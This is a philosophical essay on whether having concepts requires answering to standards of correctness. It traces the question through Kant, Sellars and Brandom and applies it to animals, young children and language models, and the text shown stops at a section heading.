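# Concepts and standards of correctness: whether thinking requires answering to norms, and what follows for animals and machines

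## What the question is and the terms it needs

Judging that an apple is red takes the concept red, and philosophers disagree about what having that concept involves. Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century and Wilfrid Sellars in the twentieth held that it involves more than reliably telling red things from others. On their view, a thinker's judgments must be open to assessment as correct or incorrect under a system of standards, and the thinker has to answer to those standards. Other philosophers think this is too demanding. Some deny that concepts bring any standards with them beyond the difference between true and false. Others look for the standards in biology, in what a creature's perceptual systems evolved or learned to do. The dispute bears on whether animals, infants and, more recently, computer programs that write fluent prose have concepts.

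In neutral terms, a concept is what a thinker uses to judge that something is of a certain kind. The dispute is over how much this requires.

### Four ways to produce the word "red"

Suppose someone holds a ripe tomato in front of a photocell that has a red filter and is wired to a loudspeaker. The light closes a circuit, and the loudspeaker plays a recording of the word "red". A parrot, trained for months with seeds as rewards, says "That's red" when it sees the same tomato. A three-year-old looks at it and says "red". A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives a typed description of the tomato and a question about its colour, and outputs "red". All four outputs are correct. What does the child have that the photocell lacks?

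Except for the language model, the comparison comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who built his own theory on Sellars's ideas. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has used it several times to introduce his whole conception of mind and language. The photocell and the parrot each have a reliable discriminative response, a regular reaction to one kind of stimulus and not to others. So does a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom adds a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others and in that sense sorts them into two kinds. If reliable sorting were enough for having a concept, the iron would have a concept of damp, and nobody thinks it does.

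Brandom accepts that the child is aware of the colour and understands the word, but he finds this uninformative because understanding is what needs explaining. Following Sellars, he holds that to grasp a concept is to know how to use it in inferences. Someone who has the concept red treats "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" and as a reason for "That's coloured". The parrot does none of this. Few three-year-olds know the word "scarlet", but Brandom requires mastery of only some of a concept's connections, and a child who refuses to call a plain red ball green has at least begun to master them.

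The language model is a harder case for him than the parrot. The parrot draws no inferences from what it squawks and takes no responsibility for squawking it, whereas a language model seems to lack only the second. A current model will correctly answer whether a scarlet tomato is red, whether it is coloured and whether it is green. Anyone who denies that it has the concept red therefore needs either a reason other than a failure to infer, or an argument that producing the right sentences about colours doesn't amount to inferring anything.

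Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in making such a model. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with a numerical weight on every connection. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over text that often runs to trillions of words. After "To be or not to", the trained network gives "be" a high probability. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In the second stage, posttraining, developers train the network further on selected examples of requests with good replies, and then on feedback.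 People rank alternative answers, and further training favours the kind they ranked highly, such as more helpful or honest ones. Nobody writes in a rule for the word "red" at either stage.

The fact that the network learned by predicting tokens doesn't show that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks the second stage of training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system came to do. Their point removes one quick argument against concepts in language models, but gives no reason to think the models have them.

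### Two notions of a concept

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "concept" means. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg distinguishes two established notions. On the more demanding one, which is tied to language and reasoning, someone has the concept red only if they can make judgments with it and give or accept reasons for those judgments. On the less demanding one, which animals could satisfy, it is enough that a creature can group red things together and let this guide what it does next.

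Cognitive scientists mostly use something closer to the less demanding notion. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and say it is relatively uncontroversial that they matter for categorising, remembering, learning and deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default view in the field is that concepts are mental representations. On that view, the belief that Dave is taller than Cathy is made up of something like mental symbols for Dave, Cathy and being taller, and the believer need not be able to talk.

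Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, report no consensus on where to draw the line between conceptual and other mental states, or even on which considerations should settle it. Theorists often don't say what they mean by "conceptual" and argue at cross-purposes. Nearly everyone agrees that the parts of an ordinary adult's conscious beliefs are concepts. For example, a driver who thinks that her left front tyre needs air has the concepts left, front and tyre. Other cases are disputed. A psychologist who has trained bees to respond to sameness, and has watched them transfer what they learned from one sense to another, may say that bees have a concept of sameness. A follower of Sellars can accept the experimental results and still deny that bees have the concept.

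People also differ in where they start. Brandom describes a choice of method between giving priority to what concept users share with other creatures and giving priority to what sets them apart. Someone who starts from the similarities will see human judgment as an elaborate version of what dogs and bees do and ask what was added, while someone who starts from the differences will first ask what makes something a judgment at all. The same pattern appears in research on language models. Millière and Buckner observe that "reasoning" and "understanding" have different meanings in different disciplines, and that unstated assumptions about meaning determine which evidence a researcher counts as relevant.

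Splitting the word in two would clear up some of this, but not all. If everyone called what the bee has a "sorting concept" and what the driver has a "reasoning concept", it would still be unclear whether the two differ in kind or only in degree. And if the bee's inner state can represent two patterns as the same when they are not, then the bee can be mistaken, and we would still need to explain what makes that a mistake and not just another response.

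### Norms, regularities and being answerable

A norm, or standard of correctness, is a standard by which a performance counts as right or wrong, whereas a regularity is only what usually happens. In a dim bedroom, nearly everyone calls navy socks black, so the usual response is wrong. Salt usually dissolves in water, and a grain that did not would be surprising but would not have made a mistake. The distinction matters for language models because pretraining adjusts the network towards the word that writers used, which may not be the word they should have used.

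The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) separates norms for action, which concern what someone ought to do, from norms of being, which concern how things ought to be. For example, a clock ought to show the right time, and this standard applies to the clock even though only a person can act on it.

Conforming to a rule means behaving as it requires, for whatever reason, whereas following it means behaving that way because the rule requires it. A toddler who happens to push a bishop along a diagonal has conformed to the rules of chess, and a player who moves it diagonally because bishops move that way has followed them. An onlooker could not tell the two apart from a single move.

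Developmental psychologists face this problem with young children. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) note that a child who imitates an adult may grasp that there is a right way to do the thing, or may just be copying what people usually do. To test this, they looked at how children respond to someone else's error. They taught two- and three-year-olds simple new games with unfamiliar objects, then had a puppet join in and make a mistake. Children of both ages intervened, and the three-year-olds in particular used the language of norms, with objections such as "No! It does not go like this!" Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2010) describe this as the first experiment on children's active enforcement of social norms. Copying is unlikely to explain these objections, because a child who had learned only what people usually do would have reason to find the puppet's move unusual, but not wrong.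 The rules of an invented game are a special case, though, because they define the game, and a child might grasp them without yet understanding that "red" has correct and incorrect uses.

*Young Children Understand the Normative Implications of Future-Directed Speech Acts* (Lohse, Gräfenhain and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to that, with an experiment on how children judge what people say. Children heard a speaker either order someone to do something or predict that the person would do it. The person then did something else. From the age of four, children faulted the person for not following the order, but faulted the speaker for the wrong prediction. They treated the prediction as something the speaker had to get right.

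Being subject to a standard can therefore mean quite different things. It helps to have one word, "answerable", and to separate four ways in which a system can be answerable to a standard of correctness:

- Others can assess the system by it. An engineer who uses the photocell to sort tomatoes will say that it made an error when it let a green one through.
- Feedback shapes the system towards it. The trainer gives the parrot a seed for "That's red" in front of red things and nothing otherwise. Sellars had a name for behaviour with such a history, pattern-governed behaviour; in the definition of 1974 that Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, quotes, the pattern is there because selective reinforcement favoured it, and not because anyone who shows the behaviour intends the pattern.
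- The system recognises and corrects its own breaches. A man calls his socks black, carries them to the window and takes it back.
- The system holds others to it, and they hold the system to it. The four-year-old faults a speaker for a false prediction, and other people will fault her for hers.

This list is a device for comparing the views of the philosophers discussed here, none of whom proposed it. Its order runs only roughly from less to more demanding. Being open to assessment requires almost nothing, since a person can judge a lump of iron by any standard they like, for instance as a poor detector of damp. The last two ways need not go together. For example, a castaway might correct his own mistakes for years with nobody else to hold to a standard.

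### The argument in steps

With these terms the view that descends from Kant and Sellars becomes a short argument:

1. Applying a concept can be right or wrong.
2. The standards by which it is right or wrong come as a system, so that nobody can have one concept without having others.
3. A thinker must be answerable to these standards and not merely conform to them.
4. So a system that only produces correct outputs has no concepts.

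The conclusion follows if "only" means that the system produces correct outputs without being answerable for them. Step 2 is enough to exclude the photocell and the parrot, neither of which has anything to connect "red" with. It does not exclude a language model, whose outputs range over the whole vocabulary of colour and much else. The case against the language model therefore depends almost entirely on step 3, whose strength varies with the sense of "answerable". If it is sufficient that others can assess the system, even the photocell meets the condition and step 3 excludes nothing. If shaping by feedback is sufficient, the language model and the parrot both meet it. To reach their conclusion, defenders of the argument have to require self-correction or mutual criticism, and explain why anything less is insufficient. Brandom and the philosopher John McDowell both set demanding conditions.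 According to Laurence and Margolis, they hold that a concept user must appreciate the reasons that would justify applying the concept, and that this is a social practice that depends on language.

Opponents object to different parts of the argument. Philosophers who deny that concepts are normative, among them Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, accept the wording of step 1 but deny that it implies a norm. They hold that calling an application "correct" only classifies it as true, and that it is a further claim that a speaker ought to produce true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on the matter.

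The opponents of step 2 reject holism, the view that a concept depends on its connections with many others. Donald Davidson had used holism to argue that a dog that has chased a cat up a tree does not believe that the cat is in the tree, because having the concept of a tree takes endlessly many beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn. Laurence and Margolis reply that on some theories of content, concepts need no such network. Their second reply, which does not dispute step 2, is that the dog may lack our concept of a tree but have one of its own, with connections that suit a dog's life. They add that most people know far less about trees than an expert does, and nobody concludes that they have no concept of a tree.

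Philosophers who trace standards of correctness to biology, such as Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske, reject step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* cite all three for the idea that the best biological explanation fixes what a state is about. On such accounts, a frog's visual state can be wrong about a passing speck because of what states of that kind are for, and the frog need not recognise the error or criticise other frogs. Daniel Dennett rejects step 3 for another reason. He holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does, and that no further fact about the system is needed.

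One can also accept the first three steps and dispute what follows for a particular system. Someone who thinks that language models have concepts might grant that producing correct outputs is not enough, but argue that a model does more than that when it withdraws a claim under challenge or objects to a user's inconsistency. As with the toddler's bishop, though the model is far more skilled, the question is whether this behaviour amounts to recognising a mistake or only conforms to the way people write when they recognise one.

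## Kant: concepts as rules for making judgments

The claim that judging makes a thinker answerable to standards goes back to Kant's theory of how thoughts come to be about objects. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, heavily revised in 1787), Kant argues that the senses receive impressions and the understanding combines them. Someone who looks at an apple and picks it up senses a patch of red, a round outline and a pressure on the palm. According to Kant, the senses cannot also supply the fact that these all belong to one thing. The thinker has to combine them, and doing so requires concepts.

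### Rules, judgments and the thinker

Kant says a concept is "something universal which serves as a rule". His example is the concept of body. Whoever perceives a thing as a body must represent it as taking up space, and with that as having a shape and keeping other things out of its place. So applying the concept requires thinking certain other things about the object, not just attaching a word to an impression. Counting shows how a rule connects impressions. Someone who counts five coins but forgets the earlier ones at each new coin never reaches five. To reach a total, she must be aware that she is adding each coin to the earlier ones, though Kant allows that this awareness may be very faint.

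The "must" in this account is ambiguous. When Kant writes that the concept of body "necessitates" the further representations, he could mean that the mind always supplies them, in which case the rule describes how minds work. He could also mean that the mind makes a mistake if it doesn't supply them, in which case the rule is a standard that minds can fail to meet.

Earlier in the book, Kant says that the understanding can use concepts only to judge. A sensory impression relates directly to an object, whereas a concept relates to objects only through other representations. In the judgment "All bodies are divisible", the concept of the divisible applies to the concept of body, which applies to things we see and touch. Body is a concept only because other representations, such as metal, fall under it, and it can therefore serve as the predicate in judgments such as "Every metal is a body".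 If Kant is right, having the concept of body includes being able to judge that something is a body, so nobody acquires concepts first and learns to judge with them later.

Judgments also come in a fixed set of forms, of which Kant lists twelve under the headings of quantity, quality, relation and modality. For example, "All bodies are divisible" covers all bodies rather than just some, affirms rather than denies, connects a predicate to a subject rather than one judgment to another, and presents this as actually so rather than merely possible. Kant claims that his list is complete, which few philosophers now accept. But one can give up the number twelve and still hold that the standards for judging form a system, in the sense that nobody can affirm that something is a body without being able to deny it, or to suppose it and see what follows.

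The parts of a judgment must also come together in a single thinker. If one person sees a flash and another hears a bang, neither thereby thinks that the bang followed the flash. Kant describes this condition in terms of self-consciousness. I must be able to attach "I think" to any representation of mine, since one to which I could not attach it would be nothing to me. Thinkers must therefore be able to take the flash and the bang as both theirs and hold them together in one thought, but they need not be constantly thinking about themselves.

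In a note to this passage, Kant applies the point to the concept red. To think of red in general is to think of it as something that different things can share, and things that share it differ in other ways. For example, a tomato is red and soft, and a brick is red and hard. So anyone who thinks of red in general must already be able to combine it with other features. Sellars later turned this into the claim that having one concept requires having many. Kant's note supports only the weaker claim that red must be combinable with something else, and further argument would be needed to show that having a concept requires a network of them.

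### "The body is heavy"

Kant needs the unity of the thinker to separate judging from association, the tendency of one idea to call up another after the two have often occurred together. Suppose a man has picked up many stones and felt weight each time. From association alone, Kant writes, he could say only "If I support a body, I feel an impression of weight", not "The body is heavy". To say this would be to claim that the weight belongs to the body, "no matter what the state of the subject may be".

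The first sentence can be false while the second is true. If the man's arm is numb, he feels nothing when he holds up the stone, but the stone is as heavy as before. If two people lift the same stone, and one reports an impression of weight while the other reports none, both can be right, because each is describing their own sensations. But if one says that the stone has weight and the other says that it has none, at least one is mistaken. So only a person who says "The body is heavy" is claiming to be correct for everyone. Kant calls such a judgment "objectively valid", which does not mean that it is true, since a person can claim to be correct for everyone and be wrong.

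Kant describes "Bodies are heavy" as an empirical and contingent judgment, so he doesn't mean that bodies had to be heavy. The necessity lies in how the judgment joins the ideas of body and heaviness, as belonging to one object whoever is thinking about it. He takes the word "is" to express this way of joining them.

"If I support a body, I feel an impression of weight" is itself a judgment. It contains the concept body, it has an if-then form, and whether it is true of the speaker does not depend on who is asking. So the contrast between association and judgment can't be a contrast between two sentences. Association by itself doesn't produce a sentence, only something like the man's bracing his arm as he bends for the next stone. The sentence about feeling weight is better read as the most that someone who can already judge could report on the basis of association.

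Association can't get any further, Kant argues, partly because it depends on each person's history. A word suggests one thing to one man and something else to another, and neither has made a mistake. Repetition doesn't help, because after a thousand stones the man expects weight more strongly, but his expectation is still a fact about him. Association can still be reliable, and Kant points out that it works because things are regular. If cinnabar, a red mineral, were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes light and sometimes heavy, the sight of red would never have led him to think of heavy cinnabar. Kant is arguing against David Hume, who had traced the idea of a necessary connection between cause and effect to custom, the habits that repeated association builds up.

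A follower of Hume could answer that experience can correct habits. A man who braces himself for a heavy boulder and finds that it is painted foam is surprised and adjusts next time, which looks a lot like learning from a mistake. A Kantian can reply that the surprise is only a mismatch between what the man expected and what he then felt. To regard it as a mistake about the boulder, he has to think that the boulder was already light when he expected it to be heavy, and this is the kind of thought that association was supposed to explain.

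I take the reply to show that judging differs from associating.

The example does not show that a long history of association could never produce a creature that judges. Kant himself separates how someone came by a concept, which he treats as a question of fact, from the person's right to use it. He does hold that experience could never supply the concept of cause, because we learn from experience only what usually happens, not what has to happen. But he makes no such claim about ordinary concepts such as body. The example therefore does not by itself settle whether a learner that began with associations, such as a child or a language model, can come to judge.

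### Applying a rule without another rule

Someone who has a rule must still tell which things fall under it. A further rule sometimes helps. A person who is unsure whether a whale is a fish, for example, can learn that animals that suckle their young are not fish. But then she has to tell whether this animal suckles its young, and if she needed another rule for that, and another for applying that one, she would never apply any. In *The Analytic of Principles*, the part of the *Critique* about applying concepts, Kant concludes that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught", and he remarks in a note that lacking it is ordinarily called stupidity. A doctor may know enough pathology to teach it and still misjudge a particular patient. Kant thinks that examples and practice sharpen the talent, but that nothing can replace it.

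The thinker need not be able to put the rule into words either. Kant describes the concept dog as a rule by which the imagination can sketch a four-footed animal in general, without being tied to any particular dog. No single picture could do this, just as no single drawing of a triangle could represent all right-angled, obtuse and acute triangles. He calls the procedure "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul" and doubts that we will ever find out how it works.

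If Kant is right, every use of a concept ultimately depends on an act that no further rule guides, and he says little about what distinguishes a correct act from one the person was merely inclined to perform. He can say that the doctor's diagnosis was wrong if the patient did not have the disease, but this assumes that it is already settled which conditions count as that disease. Ludwig Wittgenstein later made this problem central to his discussion of rules.

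The concession also narrows the gap between concepts and trained responses. If people learn a skill from examples, cannot fully describe it, and exercise it without consulting a rule, it seems rather like what a parrot learns from a trainer. Kant would say that the doctor also understands the disease in general, apart from any one patient, and can use that understanding in other judgments. That is a real difference, but it comes from his account of judgment, and the regress argument gives no reason to think that skilled sorting requires such understanding.

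### Acting on the idea of a law, and what animals can do

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, meaning its idea of what they require. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. A man who repays a loan because he thinks people should pay their debts acts on his idea of a law. He could have misunderstood the law, or understood it and kept the money. This is an early version of the distinction between conforming to a rule and following one.

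Kant places animals among the things that conform to rules. Leech (2017), in *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws*, quotes a passage from the *Jäsche Logic* on how fish and birds move according to rules. Benjamin Jäsche put this handbook together from Kant's lecture materials in 1800. But Kant thinks that animals, unlike falling stones, can tell things apart. In *The False Subtlety of the Four Syllogistic Figures*, an essay of 1762, he grants that a dog tells roast meat from bread, because the two affect it differently and arouse different desires. He thinks the dog cannot recognise the difference as a difference, since that means judging that the meat is not bread.

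Kant kept to this view. According to the *Jäsche Logic*, animals are acquainted with objects but do not have the conscious knowledge of them that Kant calls cognition. In a 1789 letter to Marcus Herz, he imagines himself as an animal. His sensory representations could still follow one another in an orderly way through association and influence his feelings and desires, but he would not know any object through them.

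Scholars disagree about how much mental life Kant allows animals. Browning argues from *The False Subtlety* that Kant takes them to have no consciousness at all, while others think the same text allows them more. *Mental Life without Concepts and Animal Cognition in Kant's Philosophy* interprets Kant as holding that an animal's sensations, impulses and responses work together without representing objects in the strict sense. The paper replies to scholars who argue that Kant cannot have thought perception requires concepts, because he allowed animals perception but denied them concepts.

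Kant had no experiments to go on, and his distinction does not by itself show that animals lack the higher ability. It shows that telling meat from bread is not enough to prove they have it. An animal that could respond to difference as such, in pairs of unfamiliar things, would at least be a harder case for him than the dog with the roast.

### Whether the laws of logic are norms

If thinking essentially involves standards, the laws of logic look like the clearest examples. The *Jäsche Logic* says that logic is about "how we ought to think", not how we do, and most readers have concluded that Kant regards the laws of logic as norms. Tolley (2006), in *Kant on the Nature of Logical Laws*, argues that they are mistaken. He defines a norm as a law that its subjects can break without ceasing to be the kind of thing it governs, and that stays in force even if nobody follows it. Traffic laws are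 norms, since someone who speeds is still a driver. The laws of geology are not norms for stones, because they distinguish stones from other things, and nothing that broke them would be a stone.

Tolley holds that, for Kant, the laws of logic apply to thinking roughly as the laws of geology apply to stones. Kant writes that without the rules of logic "no use of the understanding takes place", and in a 1790 polemic that whatever conflicts with the principle of contradiction is not even a thought. Tolley compares this with Kant's ethics. A perfectly rational being, with what Kant calls a holy will, could not act against the moral law, so it makes no sense to tell it what it ought to do. Human beings need the "ought" because their inclinations pull against their reason. But Kant's logic concerns the understanding by itself, with nothing to pull against it.

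Tolley argues that illogical thinking is, strictly speaking, impossible, and that people who seem to think illogically have mistaken something else for thinking. In the argument "Feathers are light; nothing light is dark; so no feathers are dark," the word "light" changes its meaning halfway. On Tolley's account, the speaker has only put some sentences in a row and wrongly judged that they formed an inference. This is an ordinary false judgment about the speaker's own thinking. The account works fairly well for ambiguous words, but it is less convincing for a student who reasons that rain makes the street wet, that the street is wet, and that it must therefore have rained. She may never have considered whether she was inferring anything, and her mistake seems to be about the rain rather than her own thinking.

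Leech proposes a way to keep the "ought" while still holding that logic defines what thinking is. On her reading, the laws of logic are like the rules of football rather than the rule that a sonnet has fourteen lines. A twelve-line poem isn't a sonnet at all, but a footballer who punches the ball is still playing football, as long as punching it counts as a foul. Similarly, a mental act counts as thinking if it is right or wrong by the laws of logic, even if it breaks them, so illogical thoughts are possible but bad.

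Leech's evidence is partly that Kant's own arguments would otherwise make no sense. He sets out pairs of arguments that seem to prove both that the world is finite and that it is infinite, and a reader has to entertain the contradiction to see what is wrong. He also describes thinking consistently as a difficult achievement, which would be odd if nobody could think inconsistently. The passages in which he calls a contradictory judgment "nothing" count against her reading. Leech takes them to mean that such a judgment can have no object, as nothing could be a square circle, although we understand the phrase well enough to know why. She can't explain the remark that a contradiction is not even a thought in this way, and has to set it aside as overstated. Tolley has a similar problem with the "ought", which appears in several sets of lecture notes but, to his knowledge, in nothing that Kant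 prepared for publication himself. *Kant on the Nature of Logical and Moral Laws* (2023) defends the view that Kant held both conceptions of logic, just as he held that the moral law binds human beings as a norm and describes a holy will.

The outcome matters to anyone who cites Kant to support the claim that thinkers must answer to norms. If Tolley is right, a thinker cannot break the laws of logic while thinking, and any "ought" comes from outside logic, for instance from our interest in finding out the truth. Whether or not he is right, "The body is heavy" can be false and still be a judgment.

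Leech's reading fits the claim better, but it raises the question of what it takes to be subject to logic, since people can assess even a parrot's squawks by the law of contradiction. She suggests that thinkers must be sensitive to correction, so that with enough prompting they can see a logical mistake and will put it right. They don't have to know the laws, because then only logicians would think. Her condition comes close to requiring self-correction, and it is hard to check, because a pupil who drops one of two contradictory claims may have noticed the conflict or may only be reacting to the teacher's frown.

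## Sellars: why having one concept requires having many

Wilfrid Sellars thought that nobody can have one thought without having others to check it against, much as a pupil can notice a contradiction only if she has at least two claims to compare. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars (1962) writes that being able to think means being able to "measure one's thoughts by standards of correctness, of relevance, of evidence". He therefore requires much more than Kant did in his note on red, where Kant required only one other feature.

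### The whole before its parts

Suppose a woman notices that her neighbour's car is gone and thinks he is on holiday. Her thought is correct if he is on holiday. The missing car is relevant evidence, unlike the colour of his front door, but it is fairly weak because the car may be at a garage for repairs. To see any of this, she needs thoughts about cars, garages and holidays, each of which she could check in the same way. If Sellars is right that thinking requires the ability to check thoughts like this, no creature can ever have had just one thought, because it would have had nothing to check that thought against.

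Sellars concludes that a conceptual framework, "however sketchy", comes before its parts. He means that nobody could build one out of pieces that were already concepts, though the pieces may have existed earlier as something else. A shell, for example, can become money only within a practice in which people pay with shells, price things in them and accept them from one another. Sellars thinks that our ancestors' habits and reactions likewise could become concepts only together. He calls this change "a jump to a level of awareness which is irreducibly new" and says that human beings came into existence with it.

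He qualifies this almost at once. The essay contrasts two pictures of human beings. In the "manifest image", they are persons who deliberate, judge and act, and people refine this picture by careful observation, without postulating imperceptible things. The "scientific image" comes from theories that do postulate such things. Sellars writes that the difference between humans and their precursors is irreducible in the manifest image but reducible in the scientific one. So he did not think the jump was a miracle. He remarks that the puzzle of how humans first came to think of themselves as human supports "the last stand of Special Creation".

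Sellars also takes a step in this passage that he does not defend there. He moves from the claim that thinking occurs only within a framework that makes it possible to criticise a thought to the claim that the thinker must be able to measure their own thoughts by standards of correctness. The first claim could be true of someone whose thoughts only other people ever criticise, so Sellars needs a further reason to require self-correction.

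### The tie shop

Sellars had supplied part of the reason in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, points out that the essay's announced target is traditional empiricism, not empiricism in general, as some readers think. Traditional empiricists hold that experience gives us knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge, so they could say that we learn the concept of green by itself, from samples, and then go on to blue. Sellars tells a story to show why this is wrong.

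John sells neckties. He has learned the colour words in the usual way, but has never looked at anything in abnormal conditions. When he says of a tie "This is red" or "This is green", his friends agree. Then the shop gets electric lighting. John offers a customer, Jim, a tie that he says is green. Jim disagrees and takes him outside, where John admits that the tie is blue. John insists that it was green in the shop, but Jim replies that ties don't change colour when they are moved. John wonders whether electric light changes the colour and daylight changes it back. Jim thinks that would be a strange kind of change, and John supposes so too. The next time John picks up the tie in the shop, he says "It is blue", but he is inferring this and not reporting what he sees. Eventually he learns to say "It looks green".

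Sellars argues that we need the concept of being green before we can say that something looks green, whereas an empiricist might think that "It looks green" reports a simpler and safer fact, from which we build up the idea of being green. Someone who says that a tie looks green is reporting an experience just like that of seeing that it is green, while declining to endorse the claim that it is. So she must already have the concept of being green. Having that concept involves being able to tell the colours of things by looking, which in turn involves knowing where to take a thing to find out its colour.

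Sellars says that John needs to do more than say "green" whenever he happens to be in daylight with a green thing in front of him. John must also know that the conditions are right. Judging by the story, this is because a man who merely responded would say "green" in the shop and "blue" outside, and would have no reason to think that either response was a mistake. To treat one of them as a mistake, he needs to think about lighting, about places and about ties as things that last. Sellars infers that one can have the concept of green only as part of "a whole battery of concepts". He then goes further, writing that nobody has any concept of the observable properties of physical objects without having them all, and a good deal more.

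The story doesn't quite support the requirement that John know the standard conditions. Before the lamps came, he had no idea that light could mislead him about colours and, if we take Sellars literally, he had never looked at a tie at dusk. Yet he surely had the concept green when Jim walked in. He took blue to exclude green, looked for something that might have changed the tie, and saw that his explanation was odd. A defender of Sellars could say that John did know, roughly, that a tie has to be seen in some light, and Sellars allows that the list of standard conditions is vague and open-ended. But John is more than a well-trained parrot because he saw the blue tie as a problem and had other beliefs to bring to it, not because he had that rough knowledge.

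### The space of reasons

Later in the essay Sellars asks when a report such as "This is green" expresses knowledge. Reliability is not enough, since a thermometer is reliable without knowing anything. According to Sellars, the report must have authority, meaning that one can infer from someone's making it that something green is there. The speaker must also recognise this authority, so Jones can know by looking that something is green only if he knows that his saying "This is green" in standard conditions is a reliable sign of something green. To know one particular fact by observation, he must therefore know general facts about which things are signs of others.

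This seems to lead to a regress. Jones could have learned only from earlier observations that his reports are reliable, and if those observations were also knowledge, they required still earlier ones. Sellars answers that Jones must now be able to cite facts about earlier cases, but need not have known those facts at the time. For example, a girl of two says "green" when her father holds up a leaf. At eight she remembers that the leaf was green and counts this as evidence that she reports colours reliably. At two she seemed to be reporting an observation, but her words did not yet express knowledge.

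This answer rests on the essay's most quoted remark, in which Sellars writes that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it empirically. If someone asks John why he called the tie blue, he could answer that light of a certain wavelength reached his eyes and set off a trained reaction, or that he looked at the tie in daylight. Both answers may be true, but the first explains what caused him to say the word, while the second gives a reason, which Jim could challenge by pointing out that the sun was setting.

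Sellars makes the remark about knowledge, but many of his followers apply it to concepts in general. A four-year-old can judge that a ball is green, and be wrong, without any opinion about how reliable she is as an observer. To have such an opinion, she would need the concepts of uttering a sentence and of a reliable sign, which she may not have. The argument about Jones therefore sets a condition on observational knowledge, and a further argument would be needed to show that the same condition applies to having the concept green.

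A different argument from the same pages does carry over. Sellars holds that empirical knowledge is rational because it is self-correcting, not because it has a foundation. People can question any claim, as long as they don't question all of them together. John could give up "The tie is green" because he still believed "Ties don't change colour when someone carries them outside". If he had kept no other beliefs, he would have had no reason to give that one up. Correcting a judgment requires a second judgment that conflicts with it and something further that helps to decide which of them to give up. For anyone who accepts that thinkers must be able to correct themselves, this is a better argument for holism than the one from Jones's reliability, and it requires less.

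### Inferences that depend on what the words mean

Sellars thought that an inference like "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" could be good as it stands, because of the concepts in it. Philosophers now call such an inference a material inference. In *Inference and Meaning*, Sellars (1953) recalls that most empirically minded philosophers of the preceding decades had treated it as shorthand for an argument with the added premise "Whenever it rains the streets will be wet". They held that this full argument is valid by its logical form alone.

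Followers of Hume held instead that the speaker is not inferring anything. Experience has given her a habit of expecting wet streets when she sees rain, and the "therefore" only makes the habit sound like reasoning. Sellars replies that this is hard to believe of claims about what did not happen, such as "If I had released this piece of chalk, it would have fallen", since the speaker is holding the chalk and does not expect it to fall. He compares the sentence with "If anything were red and square, it would be red", which conveys that we may infer that something is red from its being red and square, not just that all red and square things happen to be red. If the sentence about the chalk works the same way, it expresses a rule that permits us to infer the chalk's falling from its release, an inference that no rule of logic permits.

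Sellars concludes from this only that a language needs material rules if its speakers are to talk about what would have happened. A poorer language might do without them. To show that a word like "red" owes its meaning to such rules, he has to rule out the obvious alternative, that "red" means what it does because speakers have learned to say it in response to red things.

Sellars grants that some words must be learned responses, or language would never apply to anything, but he argues that even the meaning of "red" comes from rules that connect it with other words. If its meaning came instead from a rule such as "Respond to red objects with the noise 'red'", a learner would have to recognise red objects as red to obey the rule, and she could do that only if she already had the concept. If she responded from habit, she wouldn't be obeying a rule. The argument refutes the idea that people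 acquire the concept by obeying that rule, but it doesn't rule out every other standard that might link a response directly to red things. Philosophers who look to biology defend one such standard, which depends on what the response is for.

### What "red" loses with each link

Sellars's view is easier to assess with a particular case written out. Take the sentence "The tie is red", said of a tie that is the same colour all over. Part of its inferential role is this:

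- It follows from "The tie is scarlet" and from "The tie is crimson".
- It entails "The tie is coloured".
- It excludes "The tie is green".
- "The tie looks red in daylight" supports it, and "The tie looks red under a red lamp" supports it much less.

Suppose that Ann, who works in the shop, loses these links one by one. Without the first, she will tell a customer that she has no red ties while holding one she knows is scarlet. This is a gap in her knowledge, but one that many small children share. If she could not infer "red" from any shade, "red" would become the name of one more shade, alongside scarlet and crimson.

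When the link to "coloured" is lost, she no longer sees that "red" and "green" are answers to the same question. She might list "red" with "silk" and "striped", as one more thing a tie can be. Losing the third link is worse, because Ann will now accept that the tie is both red all over and green all over. If a colleague calls it green, she sees no disagreement, and if she calls it green herself an hour later, she sees nothing to take back. She can no longer recognise an error, though other people can still say that she is wrong.

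If Ann had kept the third link and lost only the fourth, she would understand that the tie cannot be both red and green, but she could not use the lighting to decide which it was. She would be in roughly the position John was in when Jim first took him outside. If she lost all four links, she would have only a trained response, like the parrot.

Someone can also make the inferences without having the learned response. A woman blind from birth knows that scarlet things are red and that a tie that is red all over is not green, and she can ask a friend what colour a tie is and draw conclusions from the answer. Sellars treats the learned response as part of applying the word "red", not part of its conceptual meaning, so he can say that she has the concept although she can't report colours. Her language still connects with the world through words for what she touches and hears. A language model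 that receives only text has no such responses to things outside language, so her case does not show that inferences alone would be enough for it to have concepts.

Some links are evidently more important than others. A speaker can make colour judgments without having "scarlet", but she can hardly make any unless she treats some colours as excluding others.

### Whether two people could share such a concept

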